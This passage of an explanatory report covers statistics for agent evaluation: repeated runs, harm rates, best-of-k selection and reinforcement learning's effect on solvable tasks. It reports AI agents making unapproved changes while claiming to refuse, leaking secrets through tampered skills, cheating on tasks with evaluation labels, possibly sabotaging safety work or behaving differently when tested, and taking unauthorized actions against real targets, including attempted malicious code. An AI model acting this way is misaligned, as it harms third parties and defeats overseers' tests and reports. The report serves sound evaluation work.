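Other ways of scoring would have missed much of the damage. In 12 of 16 runs of the task that required a board's approval, Llama 3.3 70B made an unapproved change but said it had refused to. A grader that read only the transcript would have recorded those runs as safe refusals. The success check in the benchmark on which Khurdi built the tasks covers only the fields that a task names. Three models that Khurdi had kept out of development did damage in 20 runs of the board-approval task, and the check scored 18 of those runs as successes.

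No model did damage in every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 runs in 16. Among the four other models used to develop the tasks, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage in at least one run. A single run of one of these combinations did no damage 80% of the time on average.

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models in the study, skipped the approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, four runs would all be clean slightly more than half the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one skipped approval. The figure of 18 is rough, because 5 in 32 is compatible with true rates from 5.3% to 32.8%. At the lower rate the tester would need about 55 runs, and at the higher rate 8.

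The evidence for a general rule is weaker. In the three models kept out of development, only five combinations produced damage, and a single run missed it 57.5% of the time on average. Khurdi had decided in advance not to treat this figure as confirmation unless it came from at least eight combinations. None of the five did damage in every run, but a sample this small is compatible with as many as 45% of harmful combinations doing so. Every run also used a temperature of 0.6, and Khurdi designed most of the tasks to produce damage in some runs and not in others. The study shows that a one-run audit can easily miss serious damage, but it can't show how common such tasks are in real work.

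More capable models did damage on fewer tasks. The smallest did damage on 7 of the 20, and the four most capable on one each. Opus 4.6 did no damage on 19 of the tasks, but it attempted 14 of those only eight times each, and eight clean runs leave an upper bound of 31% on a task's rate of damage. Its 192 runs across all 19 tasks put the average rate below about 1.6%, but the rate on any one task could still be much higher.

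### Harm that clusters in particular tasks

Two safety benchmarks with repeated runs help show how unevenly harm is spread. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave when a simulated user tries to make them break a rule. The user might ask for a confidential file and cite an expired approval. If the agent refuses, the user tries another approach. The benchmark combines 22 kinds of attack with 35 scenarios, and conversations last 14.7 turns on average.

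Their measure, Fail@k, is the share of these combinations in which the agent does something prohibited in at least one of *k* runs. It is pass@k with harm in place of success. The last column below shows what Fail@10 would be if every combination were equally risky:

| Model | Fail@1 | Fail@5 | Fail@10 | Fail@10 with equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 18% | 40% |
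| GPT-4o | 23% | 42% | 51% | 93% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59% | 81% | 87% | over 99% |

The measured values are far lower than those in the last column, so the harm must be concentrated in some combinations. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in about 3% of runs, all within 11% of the combinations. It therefore failed in about 27% of runs of those combinations, and a tester who ran one of them once would see no failure about 73% of the time. Asif and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the rates describe an agent under deliberate attack, not in ordinary use.

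The results also show that longer runs give an agent more opportunity to do harm. GPT-4o did something prohibited in 5% of runs when the conversation ended after one turn, and in 22% when it continued to full length. A harm rate per run is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how long the runs were, and a test with short tasks will understate the risk of long ones.

Agents can do harm even when no one is attacking them. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 110 harmless office requests that leave room for a harmful mistake. For example, a manager might ask for a meeting about an employee's resignation, and the agent might put the reason in a shared calendar, where everyone can see it. Each agent attempted every task five times. The main score is pass^k with safety in place of success, so a task counts only if all five attempts were safe. An attempt counted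 as safe if the agent stopped to ask the user.

GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. Gemini had at least one safe attempt on 46.4% of tasks and DeepSeek on 51.8%, so each was unsafe in all five attempts on about half of the tasks. This seems to contradict Khurdi's finding that no task produced damage every time.

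Part of the explanation is how the researchers chose their tasks. Li and colleagues kept tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had acted unsafely in about two runs out of three, which favors requests that mislead models consistently, while Khurdi aimed for intermediate rates. The number of runs matters too. An agent that does harm in 80% of runs has a 33% chance of doing harm in all of five runs, but only a 3% chance of doing so in all of 16. Some of the failures do look systematic. In half of the tasks on which GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely, it had found the relevant restriction and broken it anyway. Such a mistake of judgment may well recur in most runs, in which case a single test is enough to find it.

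Repeated runs also give a judge more chances to flag a safe agent by mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the attempts in this benchmark, and its verdicts matched the majority of human reviewers 90% of the time. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe attempts, a safe agent will be flagged at least once in five attempts on 23% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra had at least one violation on 27.3% of tasks, so false alarms could account for much of that.

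### A steady total over unsteady cases

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillSafetyBench* that the harm rate barely changed between runs. They tested command-line agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, with skills, which are packages of instructions and files that teach an agent to do a certain kind of task. In each of the 155 cases, the user's request was harmless, but someone had tampered with the skill or the files around it. A program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted, such as including a secret in the finished work. The attacks succeeded in 15.5% of cases against Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 50.3% against Codex with GLM-5.1.

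To see how much chance affected such figures, Jin and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 three times on 60 of the cases. The attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases. The team concludes that its overall results are reasonably robust to chance, at least for this agent.

The counts for each type of risk changed more:

| Type of risk (ten cases each) | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
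| Misleading context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Exceeding authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromised programs and tools | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted or leaked output | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Lasting changes and hidden traces | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Poisoned knowledge and dependencies | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Between the first two runs, the counts rose by a total of 6 across two rows and fell by a total of 6 across three others. At least 12 of the 60 cases must have changed their result, even though the overall count was 25 both times.

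This fits with Khurdi's findings. A total over many cases can be steady even when single cases are not, just as a benchmark score can stay steady while individual tasks switch between pass and fail. A company that expects a similar mix of attacks can estimate the overall rate from one run of all 60 cases. It has to run a single case many times to find out whether that skill is safe.

Sixty cases are enough to give a fairly stable total when the harm rate is over 40%, but not when harm is rare. If a test produces one harmful run on average, it will produce none 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. Two evaluators could therefore run the same test on the same agent and reach opposite conclusions.

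Users may not notice this kind of harm. Codex fully completed the user's task in 19 of the same 60 cases, but the attack also succeeded in 8 of those 19. A user who checked only that the work was done would have accepted all 19.

### A test for sabotage that found none

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for a kind of harm that may be much rarer, in which a coding assistant inside an AI company secretly does bad work on safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In a simulation of Claude Code, another model played the user and made up the tools' output. The tasks included writing training data to make a model less inclined to protect itself, which the tested model might have a reason to sabotage.

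A language model graded the runs and flagged a small share as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and judged them all false alarms. That leaves no confirmed cases, but the paper reports rates without the number of runs, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the sabotage rate. Zero cases in 300 independent runs of a model would put its rate below 1%. With 1,000 runs, the bound would be 0.3%, and an assistant could still sabotage 300 out of 100,000 similar tasks.

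The number of runs in the formula would also be smaller than the number of conversations. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the task openly, which left no chance to observe hidden sabotage. If 120 of 300 runs ended in refusals, the bound would rise from 1% to 1.7%. The model that played the user could also go back to an earlier point and continue differently. These branches share a beginning, so an evaluator shouldn't count each as an independent run.

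Some runs may contain sabotage even when none is confirmed, because sabotage that looks like an honest mistake is hard to recognize. Souly and colleagues also had no confirmed examples to tune their grader with. If a grader catches a share *s* of harmful runs, the upper bound becomes about 3/(*ns*), so catching only half would raise the bound from 1.7% to 3.3%. Evaluators can estimate *s* by planting known examples of sabotage among the runs and counting how many the grader catches.

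More runs don't help if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized the sabotage scenarios more easily, often because the stakes were so high. A model that sabotages work only when it is confident that it isn't being tested could pass any number of such runs, so the upper bound applies only to its behavior under the conditions of the test.

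### Ten runs in a real incident

In July 2026, agents in a test of hacking ability took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, across 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute was comparing two simulated networks and had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. The investigation has found no resulting harm.

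| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts work out to 16 harmful actions per 100 runs across all models, with 8% of runs containing at least one. For Mythos 5, the share was 21%. Someone deciding whether to run Mythos 5 in the same conditions needs the 21% figure, because the average over all models is much lower. The other five models took no harmful actions, but they averaged only about nine runs each, so the upper bound on the share for a typical one is 28%.

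Nine of the 43 runs of Mythos 5 were affected, which would give a 95% interval of about 10% to 36% for its rate if the runs were independent. But most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and that agent left material on the public internet that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Starting each run in a new container doesn't prevent this if the agents can write to a place that all of them can read. The nine affected runs may therefore amount to only a few independent events, and the true uncertainty is larger than this interval.

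Dependence between runs can weaken a clean record in the same way. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 clean runs over ten days, 30 a day, and harm happens only on days when a certain service returns faulty data. The evaluator has sampled only ten days, so the upper bound on the share of such days is 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent samples would give.

Conditions also varied between runs. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. Mythos 5 also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions, so the error doesn't fully explain its behavior. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such actions are in other settings, and the versions it tested are not commercially available.

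An evaluator can learn more than a single incident shows by rerunning the agent many times in a simulated copy of the situation, if someone kept the full trajectory. For example, the instructions in July didn't forbid the agents to deceive people, and replays with and without such a ban would show how much it helps. Evaluators can also use simulations to compare models. AISI has since found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models do.

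A model may behave worse when it believes it is in a test. In separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An agent that mistakes a real target for a simulated one may do things it would otherwise avoid. Test results can therefore overstate the rate of harm in ordinary use as well as understate it.

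### Forecasting harm too rare to observe

A replay measures how often an agent does harm once it is in a dangerous situation. To get the overall rate, the evaluator multiplies this by how often the situation arises:

rate of harm = chance of the situation × chance of harm in that situation

If one run in 1,000 leads to such a situation and the agent then does harm 20% of the time, the overall rate of harm is 1 in 5,000. A test of 300 ordinary runs would show no harm 94% of the time. It is much easier to measure the two rates separately. Records of ordinary use can show how often the situation arises, and 100 replays of the situation are enough to estimate a 20% chance of harm to within about 8 percentage points. The method works only for situations that someone has already thought of or seen.

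Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests without needing to see a harmful response first. They measure the probability that each test prompt produces the harmful behavior, which can be far too small for the behavior to appear in a single try. The larger the set of prompts, the higher the probability for the worst prompt in it, and this increase follows a regular pattern. If each probability *p* is converted to a score

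*s* = −ln(−ln *p*)

then, among the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above *s* falls roughly in a straight line as *s* increases. The evaluator fits the line to the highest scores from the test and extends it to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The value of −ln *p* has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

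| Number of prompts | −ln *p* for the worst prompt | Probability of harm for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% |

In this example, an evaluator who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful responses, but a million similar prompts would produce about eight. If all 1,000 runs were clean, the evaluator could use the rule of three to conclude only that a million prompts would probably produce fewer than 3,000 harmful responses.

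Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviors that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. The method assumes that people will use the model with prompts like those in the test, which is no longer true if an attacker searches for the worst prompt or a new type of customer starts using the model. The method also takes a lot of computation for coding agents. An evaluator can sometimes calculate a small probability for a single response directly from the model's token probabilities, but usually has to estimate it from many complete runs when an agent takes dozens of steps and reads the output of its tools.

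### The mix of tasks and the size of the harm

Khurdi, Li and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues all chose tasks that were likely to reveal harm, so a company can't use their rates to estimate how often an agent will do harm in the company's own work, where most requests may offer little opportunity for it. Ordinary coding benchmarks have the opposite problem, because they contain few tasks in which an agent could delete a customer's data or expose a password.

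An agent's harm rate in actual use is an average over types of task, weighted by how common they are. Suppose 99% of an agent's work is routine editing, with a harm rate of 0.01%, and 1% involves deleting data, with a harm rate of 3%. The overall rate is 0.04%, and three-quarters of the harm comes from deletions. A random sample of 300 runs would include only about three deletions. If the evaluator instead uses all 300 runs to test deletions and none does harm, their harm rate is below 1%, so deletions can add at most 0.01% to the overall rate.

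Counting harmful runs also treats all harm as equal. In Khurdi's study, one agent reassigned 189 customer cases it should not have touched, and the run received the lowest severity rating because the rating depends on which tool the agent used, not on how many records it changed. Khurdi kept the scale because any rule for weighing the number of records against the type of change would have been arbitrary, and the study's harm rates don't use it.

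When an organization decides whether to use an agent, the size of a loss can matter more than its rate. An error that costs $100 and happens in 3% of runs costs $3 per run on average. An error that costs $1 million and happens once in 10,000 runs costs $100 per run on average, but a test of 300 runs would almost certainly show only the cheaper error. Evaluators should therefore calculate a separate upper bound for each level of severity. If 300 runs contain nine minor errors and no severe ones, the upper bound on the rate of severe errors is still 1%.

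At $1 million per error, a 1% rate would cost an average of $10,000 per run, so a company could hardly rely on that test. It would need thousands more clean runs, or a safeguard that works even when the agent makes a mistake. Khurdi recommends the second approach, with a check on every run just before the agent makes an irreversible change.

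## Running an agent several times and keeping the best result

A developer who needs one working patch can run an agent several times and keep the best result. If the agent fixes a certain bug in three runs out of ten, a single run will probably fail, but ten runs will include at least one success 97% of the time. Variation between runs is useful here, because running the agent again wouldn't help if it made the same mistake every time.

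Engineers call this procedure best-of-*k*. The developer runs the agent *k* times independently on the same task, and a selector, such as a test suite or another model, picks one result to keep.

Pass@k is the success rate that best-of-*k* would reach with a perfect selector. An evaluator can calculate it because a benchmark's hidden tests show which runs succeeded. A developer with a new bug has no hidden tests, so the selector has to rely on weaker evidence.

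### What real selectors achieve

A perfect selector, which always picks a correct result if there is one, would often solve many more tasks than a random pick. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports 16 runs of each of two open models on every task in SWE-bench Verified. With Qwen3-32B, a random pick solved 22.6% of the tasks, and a perfect selector would have solved 51.4%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the figures were 39.6% and 65.6%.

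*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose between runs. The model reads the trajectories of two runs side by side and scores each from 1 to 20 on three questions: whether the run met every requirement, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. The program averages all 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, instead of taking only the most likely one. It repeats the whole judgment eight times. A tournament of these comparisons determines which result to keep.

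Averaging the scores helps in close cases. In one task, the agent had to speed up a slow database query. In one run, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and checked that the new one returned the same data. In another, it skipped this check, and its query was wrong. A judge that gave each run a single score from 1 to 5 rated them equal in 88 of 100 trials, while the correct run had the higher averaged 20-point score in 77.

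Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) took a cheaper approach in *CliffCompaction*. They trained a small classifier on features such as the number of steps, the length of the solution and how many lines it shares with the other runs' solutions. To choose among one model's runs, they used a classifier trained on a different model's runs. They also tested this selection method with a technique that makes each run cheaper by deleting long tool outputs whenever the conversation grows past a limit.

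| Runs to choose from | Average single run | Perfect selector | Actual selector | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, five runs of GPT-5.5, model as judge | 83.1% | 92.1% | 86.5% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one run from each of three models, model as judge | 76.1% | 84.4% | 78.2% | 25% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, three runs of Kimi K2.6, classifier | 59.2% | 70.8% | 64.0% | 41% |
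| The same with shortened conversations | 61.4% | 74.2% | 69.7% | 65% |

The gains matter to a company with thousands of tasks, but they are small on these benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so a gain of 3.4 points means three more tasks solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% alone, and choosing among the results of all three added only 1.4 points.

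A model can also judge its own runs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a similar tournament, with three or five runs per task, improved the model's accuracy on all six benchmarks its developers tried.

### Why retries reach a ceiling

A developer who has tests can simply rerun the agent until a result passes. Suppose the agent succeeds at the task with probability *p*, and the tests accept every correct result but also a share *f* of wrong ones. Each run then ends in one of three ways:

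- The result is correct and passes, with probability *p*.
- The result is wrong but passes anyway, with probability (1 − *p*)*f*.
- The result is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), and the agent tries again.

The developer keeps the first result that passes. The chance that it is correct is therefore

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of retries doesn't appear in this formula, so it is a ceiling on what any number of runs can achieve. If the developer allows at most *k* runs, the chance of getting a correct result is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that anything passes at all, which is 1 − ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))ᵏ. The table uses tests that catch nine wrong results in ten (*f* = 0.1):

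| Success rate of one run | Runs allowed | Correct result | Wrong result | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| 0.30 | 3 | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.30 | No limit | 81% | 19% | – |
| 0.02 | 1 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 3 | 5% | 26% | 69% |
| 0.02 | 10 | 12% | 59% | 28% |
| 0.02 | No limit | 17% | 83% | – |

At a success rate of 0.02, the agent produces 49 wrong results for every correct one, and about five of the 49 pass the tests. Pass@100 for this task is 87%, but a developer who relied on these tests to choose a result would have at most a 17% chance of choosing a correct one. Stricter tests help far more than extra runs. If only one wrong result in a hundred passed, the maximum would rise to 67%.

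Tests that reject some correct results also lower the ceiling, unless they never accept a wrong one. If the tests in the example also rejected half of the correct results, the ceiling at a success rate of 0.30 would fall from 81% to 68%, because a wrong result would be more likely to pass before a correct one did.

In practice, *f* may be well above 0.1. If an agent scores 75% on SWE-bench's original tests and a fifth of the accepted patches are wrong, as the SWE-ABS project found for leading agents, its true success rate is 60%. The tests have then accepted 15 of every 40 wrong patches, so *f* is about 0.38.

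Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first measured this effect on code. They had language models write at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem and used the benchmark's original tests to select among them. They then ran a much larger set of tests to check which of the accepted solutions were correct. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often, as the formula predicts. For some of these models, even an accepted solution was less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's first attempt, so no number of retries would have let them match it.

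Those models are now old, and each problem needed only a single function. For current agents, the limit is high on tasks they usually solve, but it still applies to hard tasks, which developers are most tempted to keep retrying.

The share of accepted solutions that were wrong also grew as Stroebl and colleagues allowed more attempts. On any one task, the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as the first. But easy tasks pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where more of the accepted solutions are wrong.

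The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much damage a wrong result does. If accepting a wrong result costs *c* times as much as a correct one is worth, another run pays off only when

*p* > *c*(1 − *p*)*f*

With *c* = 4 and *f* = 0.1, the success rate has to be at least 0.29. Stroebl and colleagues found that at this cost ratio, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computing were free. At high enough ratios, it was better not to use the model at all.

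### Choosing by a score

When results are scored, best-of-*k* can help even if every run succeeds. Reporting only the luckiest run makes an agent look better than it usually is, but someone who keeps that run's result does benefit from the higher score. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above it.

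Most of the benefit comes from the early runs. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, about 100 times on each of 12 long tasks, such as speeding up GPU programs and formalizing a mathematical proof. Depending on the task, 20 runs achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 runs did.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested this approach on an ordinary job in their flight-delay experiment. They rejected any run that broke the task's rules, picked the remaining run with the best predictions on the 2006 flights the agents could use, and scored it on the million hidden flights. With three attempts, the median AUC rose from 0.7412 to 0.7493, a gain of 0.0081 (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098). With ten attempts, the gain was 0.0136.

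Going from one attempt to ten mainly protected against a bad run. It raised the AUC by 0.0240 at the 5th percentile but by only 0.0076 at the 95th.

In this experiment, the selector produced the same medians as choosing directly on the hidden flights would have. But on flights from 2007, the gain from three attempts shrank to 0.0022, about a quarter of its original size, because a run's rank in one year was only loosely related to its rank in the next (a correlation of 0.38 within each agent). A team should therefore select on data that resemble future use as closely as possible, and confirm the choice on data that neither the agent nor the selector has used.

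### Checking the rules before ranking

Choosing runs by score alone tends to favor runs that cheated, because cheating is often the easiest way to get a very high score. Ten of the 312 flight-delay runs broke the rules, and the seven highest scores all came from those ten. The rules required the program to learn only from the training file, but five of the runs trained on the labeled evaluation flights, and the other five computed statistics from the whole batch of flights they were predicting.

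None of the ten programs had access to the hidden answers, and training on extra flights from the same year may have made some of them better at predicting. But they still weren't what the task asked for, and a program that needs a whole batch of flights could fail for someone who wants a prediction for a single flight.

The top seven runs are 2.2% of all runs. If an agent produced runs like these at the same rate, a selector that always took the highest score would pick one 7% of the time with three attempts and 20% of the time with ten. This wouldn't be visible in the typical result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the rule-breakers raised the median best-of-ten AUC only from 0.7548 to 0.7565.

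Tests have the same weakness. Suppose an agent solves a task properly in 2% of runs and passes the tests with a trick in another 2%, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. Even if the tests catch every ordinary mistake, half of the passing results will be tricks.

The remedy is to check every run and reject those that broke the rules before comparing scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka wrote two programs that traced the evaluation labels and batch statistics through each run's code. They read every case the programs flagged and cleared seven that the rules allowed. Even with rejections, three attempts had at least a 99.88% chance of including a valid run.

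Such checks find only the violations someone thought to look for, so it is better to make cheating impossible. A team can keep the evaluation labels on a separate server that returns only a score, and can test whether the prediction for one flight changes when the other flights in the batch change. For ordinary coding tasks, a developer can keep the tests where the agent can't read or edit them.

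Clear instructions also help. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment with 13 agents on 34 machine-learning tasks, in which users kept pressing for a higher score on a public test file. The researchers found that agents exploited the file in 403 runs, and that explicitly telling them not to use its labels mostly stopped this.

Throwing away a bad result also doesn't undo what the run did. If each run has a 1% chance of damaging something outside its container, ten runs have about a 10% chance, whichever result the selector keeps.

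### Different attempts or the same idea again

Extra runs help only if they differ in something that affects success, such as the diagnosis of a bug, the file edited or the algorithm used. Ten patches with different comments but the same wrong change will all fail. An evaluator can check whether the differences matter by grouping the runs by approach and comparing the groups' success rates. Text similarity is a poor guide because two patches can look very different and behave identically, and a single changed character can decide whether a program works.

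In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025), Audran-Reiss and colleagues studied agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions. Agents that came up with more varied ideas tended to do better. The team then controlled how varied the ideas were in an experiment, and more variety led to better results. Variety may help less with a bug that has only one sensible fix than with a competition, which has many possible solutions.

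Restarting an agent is one way to get a different approach. In experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues, the average score on one task, classifying the points of a network, was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two separate six-hour runs take the same total time as one twelve-hour run, but keeping the better of the two adds almost 7 points on average, given a standard deviation of about 12 points.

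Letting agents share notes has mixed effects. When ten agents on the same task could post notes in a shared forum, the team scored 79.0 on average, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten agents working alone. But the agents also copied one another. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. On all four tasks tested with very large teams, scores fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 on each of these tasks, by 8% to 30%, probably because the separate teams did not all settle on the same solution. The very large teams ran only a few times, so the exact size of this advantage is uncertain.

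Using different models doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. The three models that Kwok and colleagues combined on SWE-bench Verified each failed about 24% of the tasks. If their failures had been unrelated, all three would have failed on about 1.4% of tasks, but they did so on 15.6%. So when any one model failed a task, the other two also failed it about two-thirds of the time. The models may not have made the same error each time, since some tasks are hard and others have faulty tests that reject every correct patch.

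Mistakes that runs share can also mislead the selector. The classifier built by Nguyen and colleagues uses agreement between runs as a sign of correctness, which works as long as correct solutions resemble each other more than wrong ones do. If an agent misreads a request the same way in seven of ten runs, agreement counts in favor of the misreading.

A judging model can repeat its own mistakes too. Kwok and colleagues' judge picked the correct run from a pair 74.7% of the time with one reading and 77.5% with the average of sixteen. If each reading were an independent judgment with 74.7% accuracy, a majority of sixteen would be right about 98% of the time, so the judge must make many of the same errors at every reading. Asking it three different questions also raised its accuracy only modestly, from about 76% to 78.3%. Running the program may reveal more than having a model read the code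 again.

### Whether training narrows what repeated runs can reach

Developers train most leading models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. This should raise the success rate of a single run, but it might also make the model rely on a few approaches and stop trying others that occasionally work.

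In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one or a few tries, but the originals caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 tries before reinforcement learning than after it.

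Yue and colleagues also followed one model through its training. Its single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve within 256 tries fell. The original model could also solve nearly all of the problems that a trained model solved. Sampling from the trained model at a higher temperature did not restore what it had lost, so less random wording wasn't the only cause. The researchers concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, without teaching it new ones. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions did add new ones, though.

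Their programming results matter most here because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, while flawed reasoning can still produce the right number. But the models wrote each program in a single pass. An agent that uses tools can build on what it finds, and several later studies suggest that this changes the conclusion.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a small model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the first, the original model solved 77 within 64 tries and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. Two equally able models would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. On a second set of 100 questions, the trained model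 again gained five and lost one. The two sets together are stronger evidence of a difference, because equally able models would produce a split at least as uneven as ten to two only 4% of the time.

A model with a 1% success rate on a question would fail all 64 tries about half the time. Some of the gains and losses that both sides count may therefore be rare successes that appeared by chance in only one set of tries.

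The conditions of training seem to matter as well:

- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training made some previously unsolved problems solvable within 256 tries, but that the model lost more and more others as training went on. Learning only from problems it had failed in all eight training attempts produced a net gain.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved results for both one try and 32 tries when it came early. After the model had studied worked solutions to the same problems, it slightly lowered the 32-try result.
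- *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training extended what agents could solve, mainly by making them better at long tasks and at recovering from errors. With fewer turns allowed, the advantage could shrink or reverse.

Other results support Yue and colleagues. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 7-billion-parameter models on 60 competition problems, with 640 tries at each. Training on worked solutions widened the range of problems the models could solve, but later reinforcement learning did not. After each stage, the models could solve some new problems but could no longer solve some earlier ones. Even when the models could run code, those without reinforcement learning matched or outperformed those with it, given enough tries.

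*What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the matter settled after testing one model. That model's single-try score rose by 2.1 points, while its 64-try score fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The 64-try scores would match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow or widen a model's range, depending on the task and the training. Most of these experiments tested fairly small models on mathematics or search questions, so they don't show how much the range of today's leading coding agents has changed. The dispute matters little when choosing a model for three to ten runs, because the trained versions usually did better with few tries. However, narrowing helps explain why a well-trained agent may gain less from each retry.

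### Several cheap runs or one stronger run

The money for extra runs could instead pay for a better model. On the full Terminal-Bench 2.0, Nguyen and colleagues spent $91.65 on three ordinary runs of Kimi K2.6, which scored 64.0% after selection. A single run of GPT-5.3 Codex cost $64.63 and scored 64.7%, so the stronger model was the better buy. Shortening the conversations cut the cost of three Kimi runs to $58.01, and they scored 69.7%. Their five-point lead over GPT-5.3 Codex is only about four tasks and could be luck, but the lower cost made repeated runs competitive.

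On the flight-delay task, three runs with the smaller model were clearly better value than one with the larger model. The best valid result from three runs with GLM-5.3 Flash had a median AUC of 0.7473, almost the same as the 0.7482 from one run with the larger GLM-5.3. At list prices, averaged over the three harnesses, the three runs cost about $1.90 and the single run about $9.50. Three runs with the larger model reached 0.7564 but cost about $28.

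In the experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues, the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored high and varied little between runs, so extra runs added little. For the price of five of its runs, several teams of the smaller model did better on four of eight tasks. Every task came with a program that could score each attempt. Anyone without such a program would also have to pay for judging the results.

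People's time can easily cost more than the runs. Suppose a person reviews each result in turn until one is correct, and always recognizes it. The average cost of a correct result is then

(cost of a run + cost of a review) / *p*

Suppose a cheap agent costs $1 per run and succeeds half the time, while a strong one costs $10 and succeeds 80% of the time. If automatic tests check every result for free, a correct result costs $2 on average from the cheap agent and $12.50 from the strong one. If a person has to review every result, at $20 per review, those averages rise to $42 and $37.50. The strong agent is cheaper per correct result once a review costs more than $14.

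## Making a safety evaluation reproducible

Suppose a developer reports that its coding agent deleted files outside its assignment in 12 of 300 test runs, or 4%. Someone who wants to check this could try to reproduce three different things:

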